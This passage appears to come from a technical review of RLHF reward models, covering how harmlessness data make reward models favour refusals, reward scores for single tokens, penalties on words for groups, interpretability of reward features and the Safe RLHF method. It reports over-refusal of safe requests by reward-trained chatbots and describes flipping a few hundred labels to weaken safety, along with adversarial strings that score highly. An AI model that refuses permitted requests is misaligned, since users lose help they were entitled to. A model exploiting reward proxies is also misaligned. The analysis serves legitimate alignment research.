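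Suppose someone asks about explosives, and there are three possible answers: a refusal, a careful explanation of school chemistry, and a recipe. Annotators call the recipe more harmful than either of the others 95% of the time. When they compare the refusal with the explanation, 70% call the explanation more harmful, since a refusal can hardly hurt anyone. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives scores of about 3.4 for the refusal, 2.6 for the explanation and 0 for the recipe.

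If annotators are now told to choose the more thoughtful answer whenever both are equally harmless, and 70% of them then prefer the explanation to the refusal, those two answers swap scores and the recipe stays at 0. The new instruction changes which answer scores highest, but not how far the recipe scores below the others.

With β at 0.1, ideal training on the difference between 3.4 and 2.6 would multiply the odds of the refusal against the explanation by more than 2,000. A mild preference among annotators can therefore produce a chatbot that almost never gives the explanation. This is over-refusal, declining a request that the model could have answered safely. The reward causes it in this case, so a policy that learned the reward perfectly would over-refuse the most.

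Anthropic did change its instructions along these lines when it came to compare finished assistants. Workers were to prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful answer to the evasive one if both seemed similarly harmless. Under the new instructions, the assistant trained on both kinds of data led the helpfulness-only assistant on harmlessness by much less than it had in the work by Bai and colleagues. *Constitutional AI* suggests that the first assistant had become more and more evasive on red-team prompts, which the new instructions no longer favoured. If so, part of its original lead in harmlessness was a lead in evasiveness. (Anthropic also redesigned the reward to avoid blunt refusals, using AI feedback in place of human harmlessness labels.)

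### Reward models trained on one kind of data

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other kind of comparison. Tanwar and Atanasova examined this more closely using six small language models, three from OpenAI's GPT-2 family and three from the newer SmolLM2 family, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one as a reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, on its harmlessness data, and on both, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 54 reward models.

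One of their tests was XSTest, which has 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Each prompt comes with a refusal and an answer, and the reward model is right if it scores the appropriate one higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The harmlessness-only models were right on 98.7% of the prompts they should refuse and 5.8% of those they should answer.

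A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would get 100% and 0%, so these models came very close to doing that. The table below converts the XSTest accuracies into the share of pairs in which the refusal scored higher.

| Training data | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 8.6% | 2.9 points |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4.4 points |
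| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 50.0 points |

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and red-team data learned to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones fairly well, but models trained on only one kind did not. This is probably because people wrote the red-team prompts as attacks, so a reward model can fit those labels without checking whether the request is harmful. The helpfulness data contain ordinary requests, for which the same refusal is usually the less preferred response, so a model has to use the prompt to score a refusal correctly in both datasets.

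Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise the drawbacks of mixing, and on many of their tests the mixed models do score lower than the better of the two specialised ones. On XSTest as a whole, though, only the mixed models give a useful reward. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, is 75%, compared with just over 50% for each specialised model.

### Robustness or a dislike of elaborate answers

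The harmlessness-only models also did well on some tests unrelated to safety. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer follows the instruction better than the other, and its adversarial subsets penalise reward models that favour superficially helpful answers. Harmlessness-only models picked the better answer in 64% to 74% of the adversarial pairs, depending on the subset, compared with 21% to 41% for helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against deception.

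The harmlessness-only models' results on AlpacaEval make it doubtful that they look past polish to substance. The easy subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and the harmlessness-only models scored GPT-4 Turbo's answer higher on only 18% of these pairs. A model that judged substance should find these pairs easy. One that marked down any elaborate answer would fail them and still do well on adversarial LLMBar, where the elaborate answer is often designed to mislead. On LLMBar's natural pairs, which aren't designed to mislead, the harmlessness-only models scored 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

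The results for individual models fit this explanation. All three GPT-2 models scored 8% or less on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and between 70% and 76% on one of the adversarial LLMBar subsets. The two larger SmolLM2 models scored 22% and 35% on AlpacaEval, but only 54% and 56% on the same LLMBar subset. The models with higher LLMBar scores therefore had lower AlpacaEval scores, whereas both scores should have risen together if harmlessness training had made the models more sensitive to instructions.

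Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off the neurons that were most active on harmlessness data. Accuracy rose by 18 points on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and fell by 7 to 12 points on adversarial LLMBar. Both scores moved closer to 50%, as one would expect if a single tendency had produced both original scores and was now weaker.

None of this shows which feature lowers the models' scores. It could be length, tone or willingness to engage with the question. The penalty plausibly comes from the red-team data, where the answer that engages with an attack usually loses. As with the student who chose Brown, the choice doesn't show which difference mattered, so the reward model is trained without that information. Christian and colleagues report that trained reward models give low scores to some words for groups of people, which may be a related effect.

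### What survives when the data are mixed

Tanwar and Atanasova measure what mixing preserves with a metric called retention. It is the share of pairs that the mixed model scored correctly, out of those that at least one of the two specialised models scored correctly. Retention was between 0.84 and 0.87 on three tests of refusal and above 0.93 on two AlpacaEval subsets, but 0.24 to 0.26 on three of the adversarial LLMBar subsets. They infer that mixing preserves coarse behaviour, such as simple refusal, and damages subtler skills.

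But retention measures little here beyond the mixed models' accuracy, because the specialised models disagree so often that one or the other gets nearly every pair right. On the LLMBar subset where retention is lowest, at 0.24, the mixed models' accuracy is 21%, close to the helpfulness-only models' 23%, and the two score these pairs in much the same way. If the harmlessness-only models got these pairs right by marking down elaborate answers, mixing did not destroy a subtle skill.

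Refusal is not always retained either, with retention of only 0.43 on a set of dangerous requests and 0.33 on a set called Do Not Answer. For the dangerous requests, the refusal scored higher 96% of the time in harmlessness-only models, 0.2% of the time in helpfulness-only models, and 42% of the time in mixed models. Mixed models scored the refusal higher for 87% of offensive requests, possibly because these are recognisable from their wording, while recognising a dangerous request can take knowledge that such small models lack. In the SmolLM2 family, the share of dangerous requests for which mixed models score the refusal higher rises with model size, from 15% to 36% to 69%.

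Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons most active on the relevant data and set their output to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered XSTest accuracy by 27 points on unsafe prompts and raised it by 27 points on safe ones. Refusals still scored higher in 71% of unsafe pairs and 67% of safe ones. The neurons had been raising the score of refusals on both kinds of prompt. Disabling them weakened the preference for refusals but made it no more selective.

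About half of the neurons selected for helpfulness and harmlessness were the same, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered harmlessness scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4. Switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the other two by the paper's measure of overlap, but its size alone doesn't explain an effect on harmlessness scores more than eight times as large.

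Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if the two transplants changed the results in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tests, compared with about +0.4 for random neurons, so the two kinds of training seem to use the same neurons for opposing purposes. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much conflict.

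Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. A correct but narrow gap gives the policy a weaker training signal towards the better response.

All these results come from small models and one dataset, and the conflict probably shrinks as models get larger. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the smallest SmolLM2 model was right 64% of the time after mixed training, compared with about 70% for each specialised version. The largest was right 73% of the time after mixed training, about a point below its specialised versions. Bai and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and also found that larger reward models handled both kinds of data better and depended less on the proportions. They warned against extrapolating from small models in alignment work. The XSTest results show what the harmlessness data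 can teach a reward model, but a large commercial one may not learn the same thing.

### How much depends on a few pairs

Other safety data have produced quite different reward models. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers that includes XSTest. RewardBench's safety section has 740 prompts, 250 of which a model should answer, so a reward model that always favoured refusal would score 66%. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3%, so it must have been right on at least 193 of the 250 prompts it should answer. It also scored 89% on the chat section, which consists mostly of AlpacaEval pairs.

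So training on safety data doesn't have to produce indiscriminate refusal or a bias against elaborate answers, even in a small model. The two studies' results may differ because of the data or because of the starting models, since Shi and colleagues began with models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Both factors differ between the studies, so we can't tell which matters more.

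Shi and colleagues then looked for what the reward models use to judge safety. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They measured how much more active each of its 16,384 features was in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the largest differences, and kept 32. GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time on a sample of 500 features.

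GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's contrast score is +0.59, and by the paper's formula a positive score means the feature is more active in the preferred answers. If the sign is right, the feature may respond to any talk of harm, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request, rather than measure how dangerous an answer is.

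The 32 features still helped find the pairs that most affected safety. Shi and colleagues used them to score every training pair by how strongly it favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. Reversing the top 0.5% of pairs, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92% to 83%. Reversing the top 5% lowered it to 72%, while the chat score stayed at about 90%. Reversing a random 5% barely affected safety. Reversing the 5% with the widest reward gaps lowered safety to 78% and chat to 58%.

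The repair also worked, but the gains were small. Removing the 4% of pairs that supported safety least raised the safety score by about 2 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Removing more pairs did not help further.

How a reward model scores safety thus depends heavily on a few hundred clear-cut comparisons and is fairly separate from how it scores ordinary chat. We would expect this under the constraint reading, since a prohibition can be added or removed without changing how the reward ranks everything else. But it is also consistent with the utility reading, because a good estimate of utility could combine separate estimates of harm and usefulness.

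### Refusals win in some datasets and lose in others

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, and those datasets differ greatly in how much people favored refusals. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to find how the two answers in a pair typically differ, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

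In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points. Deflecting or expressing uncertainty instead of answering directly also lowers it by 14 points. These results are compatible if the first penalty comes mostly from the red-team half of the dataset and the second mostly from the helpfulness half, but Movva and colleagues do not report the halves separately.

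In the Arena votes, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, the strongest preference Movva and colleagues found there. They report that users often voted for toxic content over a refusal. Many of the other votes against refusals may reflect annoyance at refusals of innocent requests. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, a model's safety score on a newer version of RewardBench rose by 37%, and its general performance did not drop.

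The Arena votes make it hard to treat every preference as evidence of utility. The voter is the user and may well be happier with the toxic answer, but the vote doesn't account for anyone the answer might harm. The red-team workers, by contrast, were told to look for harm and had no use for the answer themselves. Pooling the two datasets gives the reward model contradictory labels for similar requests.

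A refusal is therefore not good or bad in general, even within HH-RLHF. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict its labels, and none scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84. Each measure had a weak effect by itself, and the models' decisions depended more on safety framing in context than on isolated keywords. This counts against treating every reward model trained on HH-RLHF as a simple refusal detector. But refusal would also have a weak average effect if refusals tend to be preferred in the harmlessness data and rejected in the helpfulness data.

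### Ranking one safe answer above another

A reward model could recognise harmful requests and still be unable to tell good responses to them from poor ones. If safety data taught reward models to judge degrees of quality, they should broadly agree on how to rank several safe responses to the same risky request, and the rankings should at least partly reflect how well the responses serve people.

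*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that gives general information without stating a refusal. For each request, participants read an innocent or a malicious motive to adopt, then rated the response. The study collected 3,840 ratings from 480 American participants.

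Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Among the other responses, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered their opinion of the chatbot less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues then had five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the same types of response. Partial compliance often ranked last among the four types of refusal. Several of the reward models ranked the flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious.

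Stating the motive for a request changed the scores a great deal. For requests that looked innocent, most of the reward models, which have between 8 and 27 billion parameters, favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign and a flat or explained refusal when it was malicious. These models must be responding to signs of harm in the prompt, because a pure refusal detector would score a response the same way whatever the motive. The models' rankings differed on requests that looked harmful from the start. Two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower.

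Zheng and colleagues are right that the low scores for partial compliance fail to reflect what users want, but the users' ratings aren't a good measure of utility either. Participants were role-playing in single exchanges, and even those with malicious motives were happiest when the chatbot helped them. A deliberately vague answer that hides the fact that it is withholding something may please people partly because they don't notice what is missing. An annotator could reasonably mark it down as less honest than an open refusal. So the study shows that reward models and users rank refusals differently, but not which ranking is closer to what is good for people. Zheng and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each reward model, so the rankings don't show whether the gaps between styles of refusal are large or trivial.

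There is little evidence that safety data teach a reward model to judge degrees of harm, and the form of the labels makes this hard to learn. A red-team comparison records only which of two answers is worse, not by how much. If annotators agree equally often that a rude remark and a working recipe for poison are each worse than a refusal, the two can end up scored equally far below it. Small reward models trained only on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data learned to detect refusals. Adding ordinary requests to the training data produced models that could roughly detect harmful requests, and this ability seems to improve with model size.

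A reward model that detects harmful requests comes close to the constraint reading, at least for dangerous prompts, but one that detects refusals fits it less well. When a reward model scores a refusal above a good answer to a safe question, nobody had reason to flag either answer. The model is ranking them by a feature that happened to accompany safety in the training data, so for those pairs the reward is a poor proxy.

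## What has been found inside trained reward models

Christian and colleagues asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, foreign words, emoji and scraps of computer code. With a score for every token, researchers can see how a model spreads its scores across many answers to the same prompt, instead of only which of two answers it scores higher.

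The ten reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. None came from the companies behind the leading commercial chatbots, whose reward models may behave differently.

### Where the scores spread out

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a coined word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to slurs and to words for rape, murder and massacre. The one built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to scraps of code.

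Reward model scores seem to stretch further above the average than below it, whereas the constraint reading predicts that most answers score close together, with flagged ones far below. In the Gemma-based model, the average token scores about −5.3, "love" scores 4.3 and the most offensive words score about −9.6, so "love" is more than twice as far above the average as those words are below it. All ten models have a longer tail of high scores than of low ones, although the difference is barely noticeable in one of them.

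This doesn't settle the matter, because the average token is a useless answer, such as half a word or a stray bracket. Annotators would reject it too, so a defender of the constraint reading could count it as flagged. A fairer test is whether the scores distinguish among sensible words. Christian and colleagues used AFINN-111, a list that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. Scores rose with tone, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative words. Those eight models thus made finer distinctions among the positive words, which nobody would have forbidden, and this counts against a pure constraint reading.

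This is weaker evidence for the utility reading, because nobody is noticeably better off for hearing "love" instead of "wonder". The scores may reflect little more than the fact that a strongly positive word fits a question about the greatest thing better than a mildly positive one.

One-word answers are also unusual inputs for a reward model, since annotators mostly compare whole replies. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models give largely incoherent scores partway through an answer and meaningful ones only near its end. The score of a word fragment may therefore mean very little.

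Christian and colleagues tested longer answers with a search method designed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training, which swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. In the small Gemma-based model, "LIFE" with a pair of asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4, about twice as much as any single token. The punctuation may make the reply look finished, but it doesn't help the reader. Without the one-word limit, the search found a string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" that also scored highly. A trained chatbot is unlikely to write this, because the reference model gives such strings almost no probability. Still, a reward that tracked utility closely would give them lower scores.

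### Asking for the worst thing instead

Words such as "war", "murder", "slavery" and "genocide" score much higher as answers to a question about the worst thing ever than as answers to the original question. Their scores therefore depend on whether they suit the prompt, as they would under the utility or proxy reading, rather than on an outright ban.

With this question, scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. But only five of the ten models showed the effect, compared with nine when the question asked for the best thing. The models thus make fine distinctions among suitable answers less reliably when those answers are unpleasant.

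Code fragments score badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, while "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" score well on both. The two sets of scores therefore don't mirror each other, as they would if the reward model treated "worst" as the opposite of "best". "Depends" could be a reasonable answer to either question. But we would also expect a proxy for approval to score any noncommittal reply highly, because such a reply gives an annotator little to object to.

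Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may cause part of the problem by asking annotators which answer is better. People pay more attention to good features when choosing and to bad ones when rejecting, so the usual question might make reward models less sensitive to harm. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the question put to the reward model, not the one put to annotators. Testing the suggestion would require collecting comparisons of the same answers under both instructions, choosing the better answer and rejecting the worse one.

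### Agreement with 1.8 million votes

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two subjects from Wikipedia, such as bike lanes and sliced bread, and choose which to rank higher. About 12,500 users had cast 1,805,124 votes on 7,530 items. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. The reward models scored each item as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

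Kendall's τ (tau) measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Leaving ties aside, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

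| Rankings compared | Mean τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| People and a reward model, all items | 0.29 | about 65% |
| Two reward models, all items | 0.55 | about 78% |
| People and a reward model, top 100 items | 0.19 | about 60% |
| People and a reward model, bottom 100 items | 0.08 | 54% |

Two of the ten models put more than a fifth of all pairs in opposite orders, whereas models that faithfully estimated the same utility would agree almost completely. Some of these pairs will be near-ties, whose order hardly matters, but the models also differ in which item they rank first. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, "Sports bra" in another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another. These rankings can't all be faithful to one standard of value, even though most of the models have similar leaderboard positions.

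The models' rankings are also much closer to one another than to people's rankings. Voters ranked the universe first and gravity seventh, while the models ranked each about 320th on average. The models ranked feelings such as love, hope and happiness near the top. Christian and colleagues suggest that learning from text alone, without a body, may explain the difference.

A simpler explanation is that the voters and the models were given different questions. People asked "Which do you rank higher?" tend to think about importance, and the universe ranks high on that measure. The voters also chose to visit the site, so they aren't a representative sample. They saw pictures and had no particular reason to vote sincerely, and some items had as few as six votes. A τ of 0.29 is therefore poor evidence of how far reward models depart from what people value, but it doesn't support the utility reading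 either.

The weaker agreement at the bottom fits the earlier finding of finer distinctions among high scorers. Agreement should be lower within any group of 100 similarly ranked items than across the whole list, but that applies at both ends. The constraint reading doesn't depend on the order of unacceptable answers, so the figure of 0.08 doesn't contradict it. The ranking of "The Holocaust" is harder to reconcile with that reading. People ranked it last, and any annotator would surely flag it as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, yet most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

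### Words that score low whatever the question

The models do score some words as if they were forbidden. Among the 7,530 items, voters ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, but the models ranked it 5,913th on average. For "Black people", the ranks were about 203 and 6,591. In the one-word experiment, the Llama-based model described above gave "homosexuals" nearly the lowest score of any token.

The small Gemma-based model gives "Jews" a very low score both as the worst thing ever and as the greatest thing ever. The first score is correct, because the answer is hateful, but the second answer is at most odd. The twenty answers with the lowest combined scores on the two questions are slurs, sexual words and the names of groups, including Asians, Africans, Palestinians, Germans and whites. This model apparently penalises naming almost any group, whether or not the answer insults it. Other models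 have different lowest-scoring answers, and for some these are largely code.

Christian and colleagues tentatively attribute these penalties to harmlessness training. If the names of groups appear mostly in rejected answers, a reward model can lower its loss by giving the names themselves lower scores. Hate-speech detectors similarly flag harmless sentences that contain "Muslim" or "mosque" because those words were common in their abusive training examples.

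An appendix to the study offers some support for this explanation. Christian and colleagues looked at how likely Google's Gemma language models were to give each token as an answer, and added together the results for the best and worst questions. Taboo words did not cluster at the bottom of the ranking as they did in the reward models. This suggests that the penalty arises when developers train the reward model, though the comparison was informal and covered only one family of language models. Nobody trained matching reward models with and without harmlessness data, and the developers documented their data too poorly to trace the penalty to particular examples.

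These penalties are good evidence that part of the reward fits the constraint reading, since certain words incur a large deduction almost regardless of the answer's quality. The constraint is crude, because the same words can appear in texts an annotator would have no reason to flag, such as a lesson on sexual health or a history of Jewish communities. The penalties were measured on one-word replies, which have no context that could outweigh the deduction, so it is unknown how much a long, useful answer would lose by containing such a word.

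### Common words and the base model

Christian and colleagues also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones. This held in all ten models for the question about the best thing. It happens partly because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. After adjusting for emotional tone, the effect depended a great deal on the question's wording. It was statistically significant in only two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

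A word's frequency has no obvious connection with how good an answer is. The policy already favours common words, because they usually start with a higher probability under the reference model, and a reward that also favours them strengthens this tendency. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots. They suspect that the reward model inherits its bias towards common words from the base model, the language model it is built from.

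Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined this leakage by giving the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models scored words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and with communion, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were of medium size by the usual statistical standard. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in a Llama-based model.

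The same difference appears in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction training. To find out what separates the two families without choosing the words in advance, the researchers used the rearranged formula behind Direct Preference Optimization. They treated one language model as the result of training the other on some reward, and recovered that reward from the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever write. If one gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, though no user would ever see the difference. So they multiplied by the average of the two probabilities:

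score = ½ (p_Gemma + p_Llama) × (log p_Llama − log p_Gemma)

For small versions of each model, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

These results show a correlation with the base model, but other choices made by the developers of the ten reward models could also explain them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, with some of it remaining at the end.

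They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gaps shrank as the datasets grew, but shrinking them substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Results were similar for the two datasets they used. Even 100,000 comparisons were not always enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from one or both of the others after that much training. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

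The base model therefore affects the final chatbot both through the reward and as the starting point that the KL penalty keeps it close to. This is a problem for the utility reading, because when a reward model scores "freedom" above "love", the order may come from its base model's training text, even if every annotator was careful and honest. It also makes graded scores weaker evidence against the constraint reading, because even if annotators supplied only the prohibitions, the reward model might still rank the permitted answers by associations it already had.

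In these experiments, though, the annotators' comparisons evidently contained some information about how to rank acceptable answers, as well as which answers to prohibit. Training on them raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families", and neither kind of word is prohibited. But a typical dataset may contain too little of this information to override the base model. The result is also limited to single words and, in the controlled experiments, to small models. Preference data probably contain much more information about whether an explanation is clear than about whether freedom matters more than love, so the base model's influence on ordinary answers could be smaller.

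### Splitting a score into features

The studies so far give reward models answers and record the scores, while other researchers examine how the models calculate those scores. Most tools for reading language models end by translating internal activity into next-word predictions, which reward models don't make. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a set of tools adapted to reward models. It explains that a reward model ends in a single linear function, which multiplies each number in the last layer by a weight and adds up the results. Any score can therefore be split exactly into each number's contribution, but the individual numbers seldom mean anything recognisable.

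A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network SAFER used to look for safety features, can break a layer's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. It learns to reconstruct that activity from only a few active features at a time, so each feature tends to respond to a narrower range of texts than the layer's individual activations do.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a network into the reward model. They trained the autoencoder on a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of general text and only the activity at the ends of sentences. They then removed the layers above it and trained the rest on preference data, keeping the autoencoder fixed and learning one weight for each feature. The reward is:

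r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z₁ is how active the first feature is on the answer, w₁ is its weight, and M is the number of features. GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading passages that activated it. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088. If an answer activated the programming feature at 100 and the harm feature at 50, the programming feature would add 0.080 and the harm feature would subtract 0.044, for a net contribution of 0.036.

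This reward model gives credit as well as deductions, and the two weights are about the same size. A reward model that only penalized outputs would not need to give credit for calculations. But Zhang and colleagues chose these features as illustrations, and a feature's total effect also depends on how often and how strongly it is active, so these few weights can't show whether credit or deductions account for more of the typical score.

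The labels need similar caution. One positively weighted feature is labelled "ethical considerations". The passages that activate it include an offer to answer further questions and a suggestion to discuss "ways to promote equality and respect for everyone" instead. Both are stock phrases of a polite chatbot, and the second sounds like the end of a refusal. The feature may respond to ethics or to the way assistants talk when they decline a request. The difference matters because small reward models trained on red-team data learned to detect refusals without detecting harm. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", was active on a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar.

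Zhang and colleagues tested their method by changing the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. This gives developers a useful control, but it doesn't confirm that the feature is labeled correctly. Because the reward is a sum, changing one weight changes the score only where that feature is active. The test therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on preferred answers to safety prompts, which would also be true of a feature that merely detected refusals.

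High accuracy doesn't show that the labels are correct either. The largest version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, slightly above the other reward models in the comparison. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4. The pretrained features help, but a reward model without them predicts preferences nearly as well.

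Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, found an even smaller difference. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 256 directions in a language model's internal activity that best separated preferred from rejected answers, then trained a small network to predict preferences from those directions alone. The network was right 94.4% of the time on a safety dataset, 90.2% on red-team data and 93.6% on questions about truthfulness. With random directions, it was right 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% of the time. Information about which answer people prefer is evidently spread widely through the model's activity, so a predictor can do well using features unrelated to why people preferred one answer.

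## Training objectives that separate helpfulness from safety

Whether a reward acts as a constraint depends partly on how developers design it. When all the annotators' judgements go into one reward model, researchers have to work out afterwards how much of the score comes from prohibitions. Some developers instead score safety separately and write a rule for combining it with helpfulness. The rule shows when a higher helpfulness score can make up for a worse safety score.

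### Safe RLHF

Much of the later work builds on *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method from Peking University. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

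Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. This fits Coyne's suggestion that annotators disagree partly because one question is used for several purposes.

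The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The cost model also learns from the safety labels. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, give it a cost of 0, and treat each label as a comparison with that answer. For a pair of answers, the loss is:

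loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

Here σ(z) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of z, and the labels s₁ and s₂ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The two label terms push costs above 0 for harmful answers and below 0 for harmless ones.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the cost model has a zero point that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, so a developer can set a limit on cost. Across three rounds of training, the cost models classified answers as safe or unsafe with 85% to 96% accuracy, but picked the more harmful of two answers only 74% to 76% of the time. Some of those pairs were probably close calls between two safe or two unsafe answers.

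Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise the average reward without allowing any answer to cost more than 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The constant d makes the limit stricter or looser. During training, the algorithm subtracts λ × (average C + d) from the average reward, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily cost counts. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, so safety counts for more in the next update. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

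Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often gave harmful answers. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of its answers harmful, down from 53.08%. The model also became more helpful. Based on the human ratings, people would probably prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. They tested seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's comparisons.

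### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose a policy gives two answers with costs of −1.0 and +0.8. Their average is −0.1, so the policy stays within a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They warn that a policy can become too restrictive on some prompts and remain unsafe on others.

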